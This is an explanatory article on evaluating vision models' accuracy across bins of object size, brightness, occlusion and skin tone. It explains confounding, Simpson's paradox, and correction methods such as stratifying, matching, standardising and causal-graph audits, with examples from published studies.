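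Hiding part of an object didn't always make it harder to detect. The v4 detector scored 0.15 on dining tables in full view and 0.42 on tables with a significant part hidden. It also did slightly better on lightly occluded bicycles than on fully visible ones. Hoiem and colleagues note that such gains occur in categories whose objects are often partly hidden, so the detectors seem to do best on the most common appearance.

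The researchers also examined which objects the detectors missed completely, even with a confidence threshold low enough to allow about 1.5 false alarms per image. The detectors missed nearly all the extra-small objects, and about half of all the missed objects were among the smallest 30%. Still, size explained only about 20% of the uncertainty, as mentioned earlier. Occlusion lowered the detectors' confidence but did not make them more likely to miss an object completely.

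### Size across more classes and finer bins

*Detecting avocados to zucchinis* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2013) extended the analysis from 20 categories to the 1,000 classes of the 2012 ImageNet competition. It compared the two leading systems, a neural network called SuperVision and a more conventional system from Oxford. A system could make five guesses per image, each with a class and a box. It was counted correct if at least one guess had the right class and a box that overlapped the object well enough.

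A study of SuperVision and the Oxford system compared their accuracy with a measure closely related to object size. For each class, it took the box around an object in one image, placed it on the other images of that class, and counted how often it fit the object there. A box around a large object often fits by luck, while one around a ping-pong ball almost never does. This rate had a correlation of 0.9 with the average share of the image that the object filled. Its correlation with accuracy was 0.64 for SuperVision and 0.32 for the Oxford system, so SuperVision depended more on size.

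People also sorted the classes by the objects' real size, from tiny (a nail) to huge (a church). Accuracy generally rose with size, but huge man-made objects were slightly harder to classify than large ones. Many of the huge ones are buildings, which may not fit in the picture.

This analysis compares classes rather than individual images, so it can't show whether a small dog is harder to recognise than a large dog. Classes also differ in many ways besides size. For example, SuperVision classified 77% of images correctly in natural classes and 57% in man-made ones, so a size group with more man-made classes would score lower even if size had no effect.

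*The relation between object area and accuracy*, a student paper by Rijlaarsdam from about 2018, used much finer bins. He ran a small detector designed for mobile phones on the 5,000 validation images of COCO and divided the objects by area into 100 bins, each with the same number of objects. He measured the area of the object itself rather than its bounding box, because a box around a giraffe, for instance, is mostly background.

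Average precision rose steeply with object area up to about 50,000 pixels, roughly a 224 × 224 square, and then levelled off near 0.7. The score for the whole COCO data set was only 0.243 because most of its objects are small. COCO's "large" bin starts at 9,216 pixels, so it combines objects on the steep part of the curve with objects on the flat part. On a second data set with larger objects, the same network, retrained for that data set's classes, had a similar curve but a higher overall score of 0.403. A detector's overall score therefore depends heavily on the sizes of the objects in the test set.

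Equal-count bins avoid most of the problem Hoiem and colleagues had with unequal numbers of objects, but the mix of classes can still differ between bins. Rijlaarsdam also tested only one network.

### Human labels instead of measured bins

*ImageNet-X* (Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023) used human judgement instead of measurement. Trained annotators compared each of the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set with three typical photographs of the same class and ticked any of 16 ways in which it differed, such as pose, background, a smaller object or darker lighting. The typical photographs were those a standard network had classified correctly with the most confidence. "Darker" therefore means darker than these examples, and two photographs with that label can have quite different brightness.

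Most photographs differed in several ways, so the researchers selected one main factor for each, based on the annotator's written explanation. They then calculated an error ratio for every factor:

$$\text{error ratio} = \frac{1-\text{accuracy on images with the factor}}{1-\text{accuracy on all images}}.$$

A ratio of 1 means the factor makes no difference, and a ratio of 2 means twice the usual error rate. A Vision Transformer with an overall accuracy of 84% had ratios between 2.02 and 2.11 for an unusual texture, an object blocking the view, and an unusual subcategory such as a rare breed. It got about a third of these images wrong, compared with 16% of all images. ResNet-50, an older network, had a ratio of 2.48 for texture.

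Size and lighting had smaller effects. For ResNet-50 trained in several ways, the charts show error ratios of roughly 1.4 to 1.6 for smaller objects, 1.2 to 1.4 for larger ones, and 1.2 to 1.6 for darker images. Error rates therefore rose for both smaller and larger objects, which fits the peak in performance that Hoiem and colleagues found towards the upper middle of the size range.

The ratio for pose was only about 0.7 to 0.8. An image gets "pose" as its main factor when nothing else about it stands out more, so these images are probably ordinary in other respects. The low ratio therefore doesn't mean that an unusual pose makes an object easier to recognise.

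Some of the labels are too rare for firm conclusions. The main factor was "smaller" for 1,449 images, but "larger" for only 151, "darker" for 123 and "brighter" for 45. For a classifier with 84% accuracy, sampling noise alone gives the error ratio a standard error of about 0.06 for smaller objects, 0.2 for darker images and 0.34 for brighter ones. The large number of models that Youbi Idrissi and colleagues examined, more than 2,200, doesn't solve this problem because the models were all tested on the same 123 dark images.

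Dividing the images further by type of object makes the ratios almost meaningless. For a network called DINO, the ratio for birds was 12.9 when an object blocked the view and 0.0 when a person did. DINO would get a ratio of 12.9 if it misclassified 7.8% of all birds and every bird blocked by an object, which could easily happen if there were only one or two images of such birds.

Wrong labels may also contribute. When the researchers compared ImageNet's original labels with corrected ones, they found more labelling errors for the same factors that lowered the models' accuracy. A classifier that correctly names an unusual object can be marked wrong because the label is wrong.

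### Size and brightness in a current detector

In *Making the Discrete Continuous*, Pais, Faccio and colleagues (2026) binned the same collection of people by light and by size. They used a recent detector trained on AODRaw, a set of unprocessed camera images that includes traffic scenes, rain, fog and darkness. They measured light as the average number of electrons the sensor recorded per pixel inside the box around a person. They scored the detector by average precision, averaged over ten thresholds for how closely its box must match the true one.

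| Bin | Light (electrons) | Score | Area of the box (pixels) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3–34 | 0.32 | 182–14,490 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 34–60 | 0.31 | 14,490–23,642 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 60–96 | 0.33 | 23,642–36,864 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 96–145 | 0.33 | 36,864–53,234 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 145–217 | 0.34 | 53,234–78,003 | 0.46 |
| 6 | 217–378 | 0.35 | 78,003–111,766 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 378–1,203 | 0.28 | 111,766–163,796 | 0.51 |
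| 8 | 1,203–3,061 | 0.30 | 163,796–250,512 | 0.52 |
| 9 | 3,061–5,152 | 0.30 | 250,512–420,246 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 5,152–34,287 | 0.28 | 420,246–1,635,841 | 0.57 |

The gap between the best and worst bins is 0.47 for size and 0.07 for brightness. The darkest bin scores higher than the brightest, and the small peak at middle brightness levels may be mostly noise. In a separate test on sets of 500 people in low light, the score had a standard deviation of 0.02 across sets. With about 965 people per bin, that implies a noise floor of roughly 0.04.

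Most of the size gap is between the first bin and the second. The size of the remaining gap depends on how closely the detector's box must match the true one. If the boxes only have to overlap by 50%, the score rises from 0.39 in the first bin to 0.78 in the second, and no bin exceeds 0.85. At 90% overlap, the score rises from 0.00 in the first bin to 0.23 in the second. So for people larger than about 14,500 pixels, much of the remaining difference comes from how exactly the box fits rather than whether the detector finds the person.

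The score hardly falls at the largest sizes, unlike in the PASCAL photographs. The size ranges are also very different, because AODRaw's original images are about 6,000 pixels wide. The upper edge of the first bin corresponds to a box of 120 × 120 pixels, which counts as large in COCO.

Pais and colleagues set the edges of their light bins so that each bin held about 500 correct detections, rather than 500 people, which could hide poor performance in the dark. If the detector missed nearly everyone in extreme darkness, the first bin would extend into brighter conditions until it held about 500 correct detections. There were also few very dark examples, although it isn't clear how few. The paper reports fewer than 100 people below 100 electrons, but its table implies about 1,500 correct detections below 96 electrons, so one of these figures must be wrong. When the researchers artificially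 darkened bright images, the detector did fail at very low light.

### Pedestrians at night

*MobileOcc* (2025), which describes a data set for mobile robots, reports that in a manual check of 300 frames, the detector missed more people at night than by day. Its precision stayed high, meaning it rarely mistook other things for people. Measuring only precision would therefore have shown almost no effect of darkness, even though missing a pedestrian is usually worse for a self-driving car than raising a false alarm.

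*Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles* (2026) gives miss rates on night images from EuroCity Persons, a collection of European street scenes. A miss rate is the share of pedestrians that a detector fails to find, here averaged over several levels of false alarms. The study trained two detectors, Pedestron and YOLO, on real night images:

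| Pedestrians at night | Pedestron | YOLO |
|---|---|---|
| "Reasonable" (neither very small nor heavily hidden) | 7% | 7% |
| Small | 11% | 13% |
| Occluded | 22% | 28% |
| All | 14% | 16% |

The detectors are equally good on the "reasonable" pedestrians, but YOLO misses more of the small and occluded ones. Occlusion matters more than size here, whereas size had the larger effect in the PASCAL photographs. The two results are only loosely comparable, because Hoiem and colleagues included the smallest tenth of objects in their size bins, while pedestrian benchmarks often leave out people below a minimum height.

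*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) used the same collection to compare how often eight detectors found pedestrians with different leg positions, elbow positions and body orientations, and with different joints hidden. Hiding the lower body reduced detection more than hiding the upper body or head, which is a practical problem on streets because parked cars often hide people's legs.

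### Vision-language models

Vision-language models answer questions about images in ordinary language. Vohra and Xu (2026), in *Know When to Zoom*, asked seven of them 601 multiple-choice questions about small details in large photographs. Without help, the models answered between 38.6% (GPT-6 Luna) and 72.4% (Claude Sonnet 5.5) of the questions correctly.

A tester who bins such questions by object size has to choose which size to measure, because online services often shrink a photograph before the model receives it. A car 20 pixels wide in an 8,000 × 6,000 photograph is only about 6 pixels wide when it reaches Claude, while a car of the same width in a small photograph stays 20 pixels wide. Bins based on the original file would put both cars together, although one is much harder to see. Shrinking made a difference in a test with printed codes, where the smallest letters that Sonnet could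 read half the time were 4.2 pixels tall on a small image and 12.0 on the largest.

OpenAI's default setting rejected 215 of the 601 photographs because they were too large, and Vohra and Xu counted these as wrong answers. GPT-6.1 Sol therefore scored 50.7% overall but 79.0% on the photographs it received. A bin of only rejected photographs would score zero, which would make the model look extremely sensitive to image size even though it had seen none of those photographs.

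The researchers also tried to predict which photographs would cause errors by calculating whether a detail 16 pixels tall would still be readable after shrinking. This in effect sorted the photographs into two bins. For the Claude and Gemini models, at most 21 photographs fell into the "unreadable" bin, too few for a useful comparison. Gemini 3.8 Flash even scored higher on these than on the others. This result is weak evidence about object size, since the calculation assumed a 16-pixel detail in every photograph. In the one benchmark that marks the relevant objects, the median object was 36 pixels across its shorter side.

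Per-bin accuracy would also hide a difference in how the models fail. Vohra and Xu examined questions that a model got wrong when given only the whole photograph but right when also given enlarged sections of it. On these questions, the two Gemini models gave a confident wrong answer to the whole photograph 43% to 48% of the time. The two Claude models did so only 5% to 9% of the time, and more often expressed doubt. Both kinds of answer count equally as errors, but a user can zoom in when a model says it is unsure.

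Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe*, measured an object's size by the number of visual tokens it spans on each side. Visual tokens are the small patches into which a vision-language model divides the image it receives, so this measure accounts for any shrinking of the original image. On images made for the experiment, the share of objects found rose gradually with size. The size at which a model found half of them ranged from less than 0.3 tokens to 1.28 across models. They report that the effect also held on the 150 natural images they used.

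Larger objects don't always improve accuracy. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) used logistic regression instead of bins to relate accuracy to object size. When models had to identify the object, an increase of one standard deviation in size raised the odds of a correct answer by about 17% for the model InternVL but lowered them by about 31% for LLaVA. Larger objects helped both models identify the scene. The regression also included a measure of how stable the model's internal representation was, so these effects of size are adjusted for stability. It assumed a straight-line relation, so it could not show a peak at medium sizes. In *CIVET* (2025), most models became less accurate when objects were shrunk to a quarter of their size.

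### Do newer models narrow the gaps?

A better model can raise accuracy in every bin without becoming less sensitive to the factor. An early example is the Felzenszwalb detector, whose overall normalised score rose from 0.238 in v2 to 0.277 in v4. The average for the best size groups rose from 0.419 to 0.445, while the average for the worst stayed at 0.060, so the gap widened slightly. The new version did better on unusually shaped objects, where the average for the worst groups rose from 0.074 to 0.121 and the average for the best rose from 0.403 to 0.435.

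Neural networks' accuracy also depended on object size. SuperVision, a neural network, scored about 65% on ImageNet overall, compared with about 50% for the Oxford system. On the 225 classes with the lowest chance rates, which mostly contain small objects, both scored 40%. Russakovsky and colleagues found that the Oxford system did better on still smaller objects.

ImageNet-X compared 209 models, with overall accuracies from about 40% to over 80%, on the same images. Accuracy on each factor rose with overall accuracy, and models with similar overall accuracy had very similar results on each factor. Training on more data helped across the factors, but methods designed to improve robustness made no significant difference. The best models had nearly closed some gaps, such as the one for objects partly hidden by a person, though only 60 images have that label.

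Such progress can narrow the gap in accuracy without reducing the ratio of error rates. Suppose that small objects always have 1.5 times the average error rate. A classifier with 60% overall accuracy then gets 40% of the small objects right, a shortfall of 20 points. At 84% overall accuracy it gets 76% of them right, and the shortfall is only 8 points, although the error ratio hasn't changed. In the EfficientNet family of networks, the error ratios even grew as the networks got larger, so the remaining errors were increasingly concentrated on the difficult factors.

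Newer detectors do not necessarily perform more evenly across groups. Khoshkdahan and colleagues compared three versions of YOLOv12 with five detectors built specifically for pedestrians. Cascade R-CNN, an older design, had both the lowest miss rate and the smallest differences between groups.

Newer vision-language models cope with smaller objects. Shi and colleagues found that they need fewer tokens per object and can find more objects at once. But no model can recover detail that the service removed before the image arrived. Vohra and Xu tested two Claude models. On the 304 photographs that Claude received at full size, adding enlarged sections raised accuracy by 12.2 points for Haiku 5.5, the smaller model, but by only 5.3 points for Sonnet 5.5, which had apparently already seen more of the detail. On the 297 photographs that the service had shrunk, Sonnet gained about as much as Haiku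 (17.2 points versus 16.8).

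## When is another factor responsible for the gap?

An accuracy gap well above the noise floor is probably real, but it may come from confounding rather than from the binned factor. Confounding can also hide a real effect. Two invented examples show both problems. Each has an easy and a hard class of traffic sign, and two bins with equal numbers of signs, one for small signs and one for large signs.

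In the first example, the classifier gets 98% of easy signs and 80% of hard signs right at every size. But hard signs make up 80% of the small bin and only 20% of the large one, so the per-bin accuracies are

$$\text{small: } 0.2(98\%)+0.8(80\%)=83.6\%, \qquad \text{large: } 0.8(98\%)+0.2(80\%)=94.4\%.$$

The gap is 10.8 points, although size has no effect.

In the second example, small size costs the classifier 6 points in each class. Accuracy falls from 98% to 92% on easy signs and from 84% to 78% on hard ones. This time easy signs make up 70% of the small bin and 30% of the large one:

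$$\text{small: } 0.7(92\%)+0.3(78\%)=87.8\%, \qquad \text{large: } 0.3(98\%)+0.7(84\%)=88.2\%.$$

The gap is only 0.4 points, so a tester would wrongly conclude that the classifier is invariant to size.

To separate the two effects, let $\pi_{k,c}$ be the share of class $c$ in bin $k$ and $\mathrm{Acc}_{k,c}$ the accuracy on that class in that bin. The difference between the large bin $L$ and the small bin $S$ is then

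$$\mathrm{Acc}_L-\mathrm{Acc}_S=\sum_c \bar\pi_c\,(\mathrm{Acc}_{L,c}-\mathrm{Acc}_{S,c})+\sum_c(\pi_{L,c}-\pi_{S,c})\,\overline{\mathrm{Acc}}_c,$$

where a bar means the average of the two bins. The first sum comes from changes in accuracy within each class and the second from the difference in mix. In the first example they are 0 and 10.8 points. In the second they are 6.0 and −5.6, which nearly cancel.

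A more uneven mix can even reverse the gap. In the second example, if easy signs made up 90% of the small bin and 10% of the large one, the classifier would score 90.6% on small signs and 85.4% on large ones, even though it does worse on small signs in both classes. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

### Very large objects

Hoiem and colleagues looked at photographs to see why detectors did worse on the largest objects, and found that these objects often extend beyond the edge of the picture or appear from an unusual angle. Extra-large aeroplanes, for example, are less likely to be shown from the side. Version 4 of the Felzenszwalb detector scored 0.42 on aeroplanes with a side visible and 0.08 on the others, so a change of viewpoint alone could lower its score considerably.

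The results for cats support this explanation. The same detector scored 0.27 on cats that were partly outside the picture and 0.16 on cats that were entirely inside it, because it worked best when only the head was visible. It also scored highest on extra-large cats. If large size itself were the problem, its score should have dropped for cats as it did for aeroplanes. This evidence is indirect, because Hoiem and colleagues didn't compare large and extra-large aeroplanes seen from the same angle.

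### Brightness and skin colour in photographs of faces

Simpson's paradox also appears in published results on face recognition, in *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics* (2022). Wu, Albiero and colleagues used 127,319 photographs from MORPH, a collection taken in controlled conditions like those for a mugshot or passport. They measured the average brightness of the skin on the upper face, on a scale from 0 to 255, and divided the photographs into five bins at the 5th, 15th, 85th and 95th percentiles.

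They then measured how often a program called ArcFace wrongly matched photographs of two different people from the same demographic group. They used one matching threshold for everyone, set so that about 1 in 10,000 pairs of Caucasian men matched falsely. Like accuracy, the false match rate for a whole bin is a weighted average of the rates for the groups in it. The table shows false matches per 10,000 pairs. The last column combines the four groups, weighting each by its published number of pairs.

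| Both faces | Caucasian women | Caucasian men | African-American women | African-American men | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle brightness | 3.6 | 1.0 | 32.7 | 3.7 | 7.1 |
| Overexposed | 5.5 | 1.2 | 29.9 | 9.2 | 2.7 |

Overexposure raised the false match rate in three of the four groups, although it seems to lower the rate sharply in the combined figures. The combined figures are misleading because African-American women, who have by far the highest rate, supply 14% of the middle pairs but only 2% of the overexposed ones. They are also the one group in which overexposure did not raise the rate, but that result comes from fewer than 600,000 overexposed pairs, and Wu and colleagues treat any figure from under a million pairs as less reliable.

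Exposure can also distort a comparison between the groups. Average face brightness was 139 for African-American men and 144 for African-American women, but 188 for Caucasian men and 191 for Caucasian women. Wu and colleagues found that ArcFace separated matching from non-matching pairs best when brightness was between about 160 and 205. About 60% of the photographs of Caucasian people fell in this range, compared with 24% for African-American men and 28% for African-American women. Wu and colleagues attribute the errors outside this range to a loss of detail, which would probably make these faces harder for any observer to match.

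Exposure doesn't seem to explain the whole difference. Even at middle brightness, ArcFace's false match rate was 34 times as high for African-American women as for Caucasian men. But the middle bin holds 70% of the photographs, so the groups can still differ in brightness within it. The pattern also depends on the program. With a commercial program Wu and colleagues tested, the rate for African-American women was only 2.7 times that for Caucasian men, and the rate for African-American men was 65% lower than that for Caucasian men.

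Tests that bin faces by skin colour have a similar problem, because the typology angle they often use depends on the lightness measured in the photograph. *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics* (2021) found that the measured lightness of one person's face varied strongly between photographs, even those taken on the same day with different devices. Lighting could therefore explain part of the gap of about 5 points that Paul and Burlina found between skin-colour groups in real photographs.

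*TrustSkin* (2025) tries to avoid the angle's sensitivity to lighting by using lightness and hue separately. But it still defines its light, medium and dark groups by lightness, so the groups are still sensitive to lighting. *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables* estimates skin colour from face pictures with a proprietary model, which outsiders can't easily check.

Thong, Joniak and Xiang (2023), in *Beyond Skin Tone*, acknowledge that lighting, camera settings, make-up and flushing change the colour of skin in a photograph. They measure this apparent colour because it is what a computer vision model receives. Measuring apparent colour is reasonable for studying how a classifier responds to pixel colours, but it can't show that a person's skin colour caused an error. According to *Analysis of Manual and Automated Skin Tone Assignments for Face Recognition Applications*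 (2021), no research known to its authors had conclusively shown that darker skin was a primary cause of lower face recognition accuracy.

### Stratifying

A tester can sometimes separate two linked factors by altering the images. If she has only the original photographs, she can stratify them: she divides each bin by the confounding property, then compares accuracy across bins only among images with the same value of that property. In the first traffic-sign example, she would find no effect of size, because accuracy is 98% in both bins for easy signs and 80% in both for hard ones. In the second, she would find a loss of 6 points in each class.

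Russakovsky and colleagues used this method to study colour in 1,000 ImageNet classes. They counted an image as correct if either of the two leading systems labelled and located the object correctly. Accuracy was 11.7 points higher on classes with a distinctive colour, such as tennis balls, than on classes without one.

But natural classes were easier for both systems, and 84% of them had a distinctive colour, compared with 21% of man-made ones. There were 427 natural and 573 man-made classes, so about 75% of the distinctively coloured classes were natural, but only 13% of the others. When the researchers made the comparison within natural and man-made classes separately, the advantage of a distinctive colour fell to 4.0 and 4.4 points. Nearly two thirds of the original difference therefore came from the mix of natural and man-made classes.

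### Matching

Matching means discarding examples until the bins have the same mix. Suppose each bin in the first traffic-sign example holds 200 signs. The small bin then has 40 easy and 160 hard ones, and the large bin has the reverse. If the tester keeps 40 of each kind in each bin, she discards 240 of her 400 signs. Both bins then have an expected accuracy of 89%, and the gap disappears.

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) compared classes using the best accuracy that any competition entry from 2012 to 2014 had achieved on each one. Before comparing bins of another property, it matched them on object scale, the average share of the image that the object fills. It did this by dropping the classes with the largest scales from each bin until the average scale was nearly equal across bins. For the five bins of real-world size, for example, the averages ended up at 31.6%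 to 31.7%.

Classification accuracy still varied with real-world size after matching. It was about 94% for extra-small to medium objects, such as nails, foxes and bookcases, 97.0% for large ones such as lions, and 96.4% for extra-large ones such as churches. The larger objects didn't fill more of the picture, so the advantage had to come from their appearance or backgrounds.

To distinguish these explanations, the researchers looked at how often the systems also drew a correct box around the object. This accuracy was 82.4% for large objects but only 73.4% for extra-large ones. They concluded that large objects appear easier to recognise, while extra-large ones benefit from distinctive backgrounds, which help a system name a church but not find its edges. Background therefore still confounded the comparison after matching had removed another confounding property.

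They also stratified after matching. With matching alone, accuracy was 93.2% on rigid objects and 95.7% on deformable ones. But deformable objects are more often natural, and within the man-made classes accuracy was 92.3% and 91.8% respectively, which is not a significant difference. For texture, accuracy was 90.5% on objects with none and 94.6% on those with a little, and the difference remained significant in natural and man-made classes separately.

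The ImageNet researchers matched only the average scale, so two bins could have the same average and still differ in how many very small objects they contained. In face recognition, it mattered whether researchers matched an average or a whole distribution. Pangelinan, Bezold and colleagues (2025), in *Lights, Camera, Matching*, compared African-American and Caucasian women on the similarity scores that a face recognition system gave to two photographs of the same woman. Matching the groups by median brightness reduced the difference between their scores by up to 46.8%, and matching them by the full distribution of pixel brightness reduced it by up to 57.6%.

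### Standardised accuracy

Standardising corrects for the mix without discarding any images. The tester calculates the accuracy on each class within each bin, then averages these accuracies using the same class weights for every bin:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_k^{\mathrm{std}}=\sum_c w_c\,\mathrm{Acc}_{k,c}, \qquad \sum_c w_c=1.$$

A natural choice for $w_c$ is the share of class $c$ in the whole test set. In the first example the two bins are equally large, so each class makes up half of the test set and each weight is 0.5. Both bins then have a standardised accuracy of

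$$0.5(98\%)+0.5(80\%)=89\%,$$

and the gap falls from 10.8 points to zero. In the second example, the standardised accuracies are 85% for small signs and 91% for large ones, which recovers the true gap of 6 points.

With 200 signs per bin in the first example, the standard error of the difference between the bins is about 3.7 points after standardising and 4.7 after matching. Standardising has the smaller error because it uses all 400 signs. But it gives the 40 hard signs in the large bin as much total weight as the 160 easy ones, so a few chance errors on the hard signs can noticeably change the result.

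Standardising the face results reverses the order of the two bins. If the overexposed pairs had the same mix of groups as the middle-brightness pairs, their false match rate would rise from 2.7 to about 10.3 per 10,000, above the middle-brightness rate of 7.1. The 10.3 figure depends partly on the less reliable rate for African-American women.

The weights matter when the factor affects classes differently. Suppose small size lowers accuracy by 2 points on easy signs and 10 on hard ones. The standardised gap is 6 points with equal weights but 8.4 if hard signs have a weight of 0.8. Each figure is correct for a different mix of signs, so a tester should report the weights and the accuracies within each class.

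### Comparing a bin with a reweighted test set

Pfohl and colleagues recommend a similar adjustment for comparing a group of people with the whole population. They reweight the population until it has the group's mix of properties and then compare its performance with the group's. For a binned test that corrects for class, the difference is

$$T_k=\mathrm{Acc}_k-\sum_c\pi_{k,c}\,\mathrm{Acc}_c,$$

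where $\mathrm{Acc}_c$ is the accuracy on class $c$ across all bins. In the first example, $T_k$ is zero for both bins. In the second, the classifier gets 93.8% of all easy signs and 82.2% of all hard signs right. With the small bin's mix, the whole test set would score 90.3%, so the small bin's 87.8% is 2.5 points too low. Without the adjustment, it would seem only 0.2 points below the overall accuracy of 88.0%. The large bin is 2.5 points too high, so the total difference is 5 points instead of the true 6. It is too small because the reweighted test set includes the bin itself.

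Pfohl and colleagues warn that the tester has to use knowledge of how the data arose to choose what to correct for. Correcting for class explains a difference between groups if the groups differ only in how common each class is and the classifier doesn't use group membership. It doesn't explain the difference if members of the same class look different in different groups. In a brightness test, the difference that remains after correcting for class is useful, because the tester wants to know whether a dark sign is harder to read than a bright sign of the same class. But that difference also includes the effects of other properties she hasn't corrected for.

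Pfohl and colleagues used US census data to train models to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 and whether they had public health insurance. Correcting for the models' inputs explained more of the differences between racial and ethnic groups for income than for insurance. How much the correction explains can therefore depend on the task, even with the same kind of data.

They also point out that the adjustment can make a poor model look acceptable. In the first traffic-sign example, it correctly shows that size isn't responsible for the gap. But the classifier gets 20% of hard signs wrong, perhaps because it saw too few of them in training. A developer who dismissed the gap as a difference in the mix of easy and hard signs would overlook a problem she could fix.

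### Empty cells

All these methods need examples of each class in each bin. If the large bin contains no hard signs, the test set can't show how well the classifier reads large, hard signs, and the standardised accuracy is undefined. A nearly empty cell gives an unreliable estimate. Wu and colleagues' data include only 90 pairs of strongly underexposed photographs of Caucasian women, compared with almost 11 million for African-American men. ArcFace made no false matches among the 90 pairs, but we would expect only 0.03 false matches at its middle-brightness rate for these women.

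The number of cells grows quickly as the tester corrects for more properties. Five brightness bins, 43 kinds of sign and three levels of blur make 645 cells, so 1,000 images would leave many empty.

Matching has the same limitation. In the ImageNet study's object detection data, only three classes were extra-large in the real world (train, aeroplane and bus), and none remained after the researchers matched the bins by scale. Only six large classes remained, and the 95% confidence interval for their average score ran from 37.5% to 59.5%.

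A tester can restrict the comparison to classes that appear in every bin, but her result then applies only to those classes. She can also merge similar classes, or use a regression to estimate the missing accuracies. Those estimates depend on an assumption, such as that darkness lowers accuracy equally for all signs.

The method of Pfohl and colleagues can fail less visibly. If two bins share no classes, reweighting the test set to match one bin reproduces that bin, so the method compares the bin with itself. The difference $T_k$ is then zero however much the factor affects accuracy, and the tester may wrongly think she has explained the gap.

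### When not to correct for a difference

The factor itself causes some differences between bins. In dim light, a camera often keeps its shutter open longer, which blurs moving objects. Suppose a classifier correctly identifies 95% of sharp signs and 75% of blurred ones at every brightness, and half of the dark images but only 10% of the bright ones are blurred. Its accuracy is 85% on dark images and 93% on bright ones, a gap of 8 points. Standardising for blur reduces the gap to zero.

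Whether the tester should correct for blur depends on her question. If she wants to know how much worse the car will read signs at dusk, she should not correct for it, because dusk causes the blur. The answer is then 8 points, which is the total effect of darkness. If she wants to know whether the classifier has trouble with dark pixels themselves, she should correct for blur. From the corrected result, she can conclude that a camera with less motion blur would help more than training on darker images. If the dark images instead came from a different camera that was always less sharp, blur would be a confounder, and she should correct for it in either case.

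The same reasoning applies to extra-large objects. As an aeroplane gets closer to the camera, it takes up more of the picture and may extend beyond the edge. Testers should include these cropped aeroplanes when measuring how well a detector finds nearby ones, but should compare only complete aeroplanes when testing whether it can handle those that cover many pixels.

In face recognition, skin colour can cause underexposure, because darker skin looks darker in a photograph taken under the same lighting. An airport that wants to know whether its passport gates work equally well for everyone should not correct for brightness, since travellers experience the errors whatever causes them. An engineer who wants to know whether better lighting would help should compare faces at the same brightness. Wu and colleagues recommend adjusting the lighting for each person.

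### Using a causal graph

When several factors are related, it is hard to decide by intuition which ones to correct for. *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness* (Drenkow, Paul and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for choosing them from a causal graph. In this diagram, an arrow from one factor to another means that the first directly affects the second, and the arrows can't form a loop.

Their main example is a camera in poor light. It can open its aperture wider, which leaves less of the scene in focus. It can also expose the image for longer, which causes motion blur, or raise its sensitivity (the ISO setting), which adds noise. The graph therefore has arrows from lighting to the camera settings, between some of the settings, and from all of them to the image. Other arrows lead from the image to the classifier's answer, and from the answer and the correct label to the score.

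Drenkow and colleagues want to estimate the average causal effect of each factor on the score. If $M$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the effect of changing factor $V$ from $v$ to $\tilde v$ is

$$\mathrm{ACE}(V: v\to\tilde v)=\mathbb{E}[M\mid do(V=\tilde v)]-\mathbb{E}[M\mid do(V=v)].$$

The intervention $do(V=v)$ sets the factor to $v$ in every image, whatever its value would otherwise have been. This removes all arrows into $V$ but leaves the arrows out of it. If $V$ is lighting, the camera settings still respond to it, so the result is a total effect. An effect near zero means that accuracy hardly depends on the factor.

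To estimate the effect from existing images, the tester takes these steps:

1. Draw the causal graph.
2. Use it to find the set of factors $W$ to correct for. These block the other routes by which $V$ and the score could be related, such as a common cause.
3. Train a model $\hat\mu(w,v)$ to predict whether the classifier is right from the values of $W$ and $V$. Drenkow and colleagues used a random forest, which averages many decision trees.
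4. For every image, predict the score with $V=\tilde v$ and with $V=v$, leaving $W$ as it is.
5. Average the differences over all images in the data set $\mathcal{D}$:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{ACE}}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{w\in\mathcal{D}}\big[\hat\mu(w,\tilde v)-\hat\mu(w,v)\big].$$

If $W$ were the class of sign and $\hat\mu$ returned the accuracy in each cell, this formula would give the difference between two standardised accuracies, weighted by the class mix of the whole test set. The random forest lets us correct for several factors at once, but its predictions for nearly empty cells still depend on data from other cells.

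Drenkow and colleagues tested the method on artificial data, where they could calculate the true effects. They used ten kinds of image damage, including blur, several types of noise, and changes in contrast and brightness. They created ten random causal graphs, each with five of these factors and a 50% chance of an arrow between any two. Each graph defined a "domain", meaning a set of imaging conditions. For each domain, they produced 50,000 damaged versions of ImageNet photographs. Each factor had a severity of 0, 1 or 2, which often depended on the severity of other factors.

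They tested three networks (ResNet50, ConvNext-B and Swin-B), none of which had trained on damaged images. To find the true effect of a factor, they produced images with its severity fixed at 0 and then at 1, let the factors that depended on it change accordingly, and compared each network's accuracy on the two sets.

The average error of the estimates was 0.76 points for ResNet50, 0.79 for Swin-B and 0.91 for ConvNext-B. For comparison, the 50 true effects on ResNet50 averaged a loss of about 9 points. The largest error in a single estimate was about 2.9 points. In one domain, the estimated loss from the brightness change was 1.7 points for ResNet50, but the true effect was almost exactly zero. A small estimated effect is therefore weak evidence that the factor matters.

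The effect of a factor also depended heavily on the other factors present. This table shows the true loss of accuracy, in percentage points, when the severity of impulse noise (random black and white pixels) rose from 0 to 1:

| Network | Impulse noise alone | First domain | Second domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 29.1 | 7.0 | 12.4 |
| ConvNext-B | 12.4 | 4.5 | 12.5 |
| Swin-B | 10.8 | 4.9 | 9.9 |

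In a test of impulse noise alone, ResNet50 seems more than twice as sensitive as ConvNext-B, but in the second domain the two networks lose almost the same amount of accuracy to it. One likely reason is that ResNet50 was already misclassifying many images because of other damage. Its accuracy was 76.1% on clean images but averaged 39.8% in the first domain and 33.4% in the second, so it had fewer right answers to lose. A developer who tests each kind of damage separately could therefore misjudge how much it matters in practice and which network is more robust.

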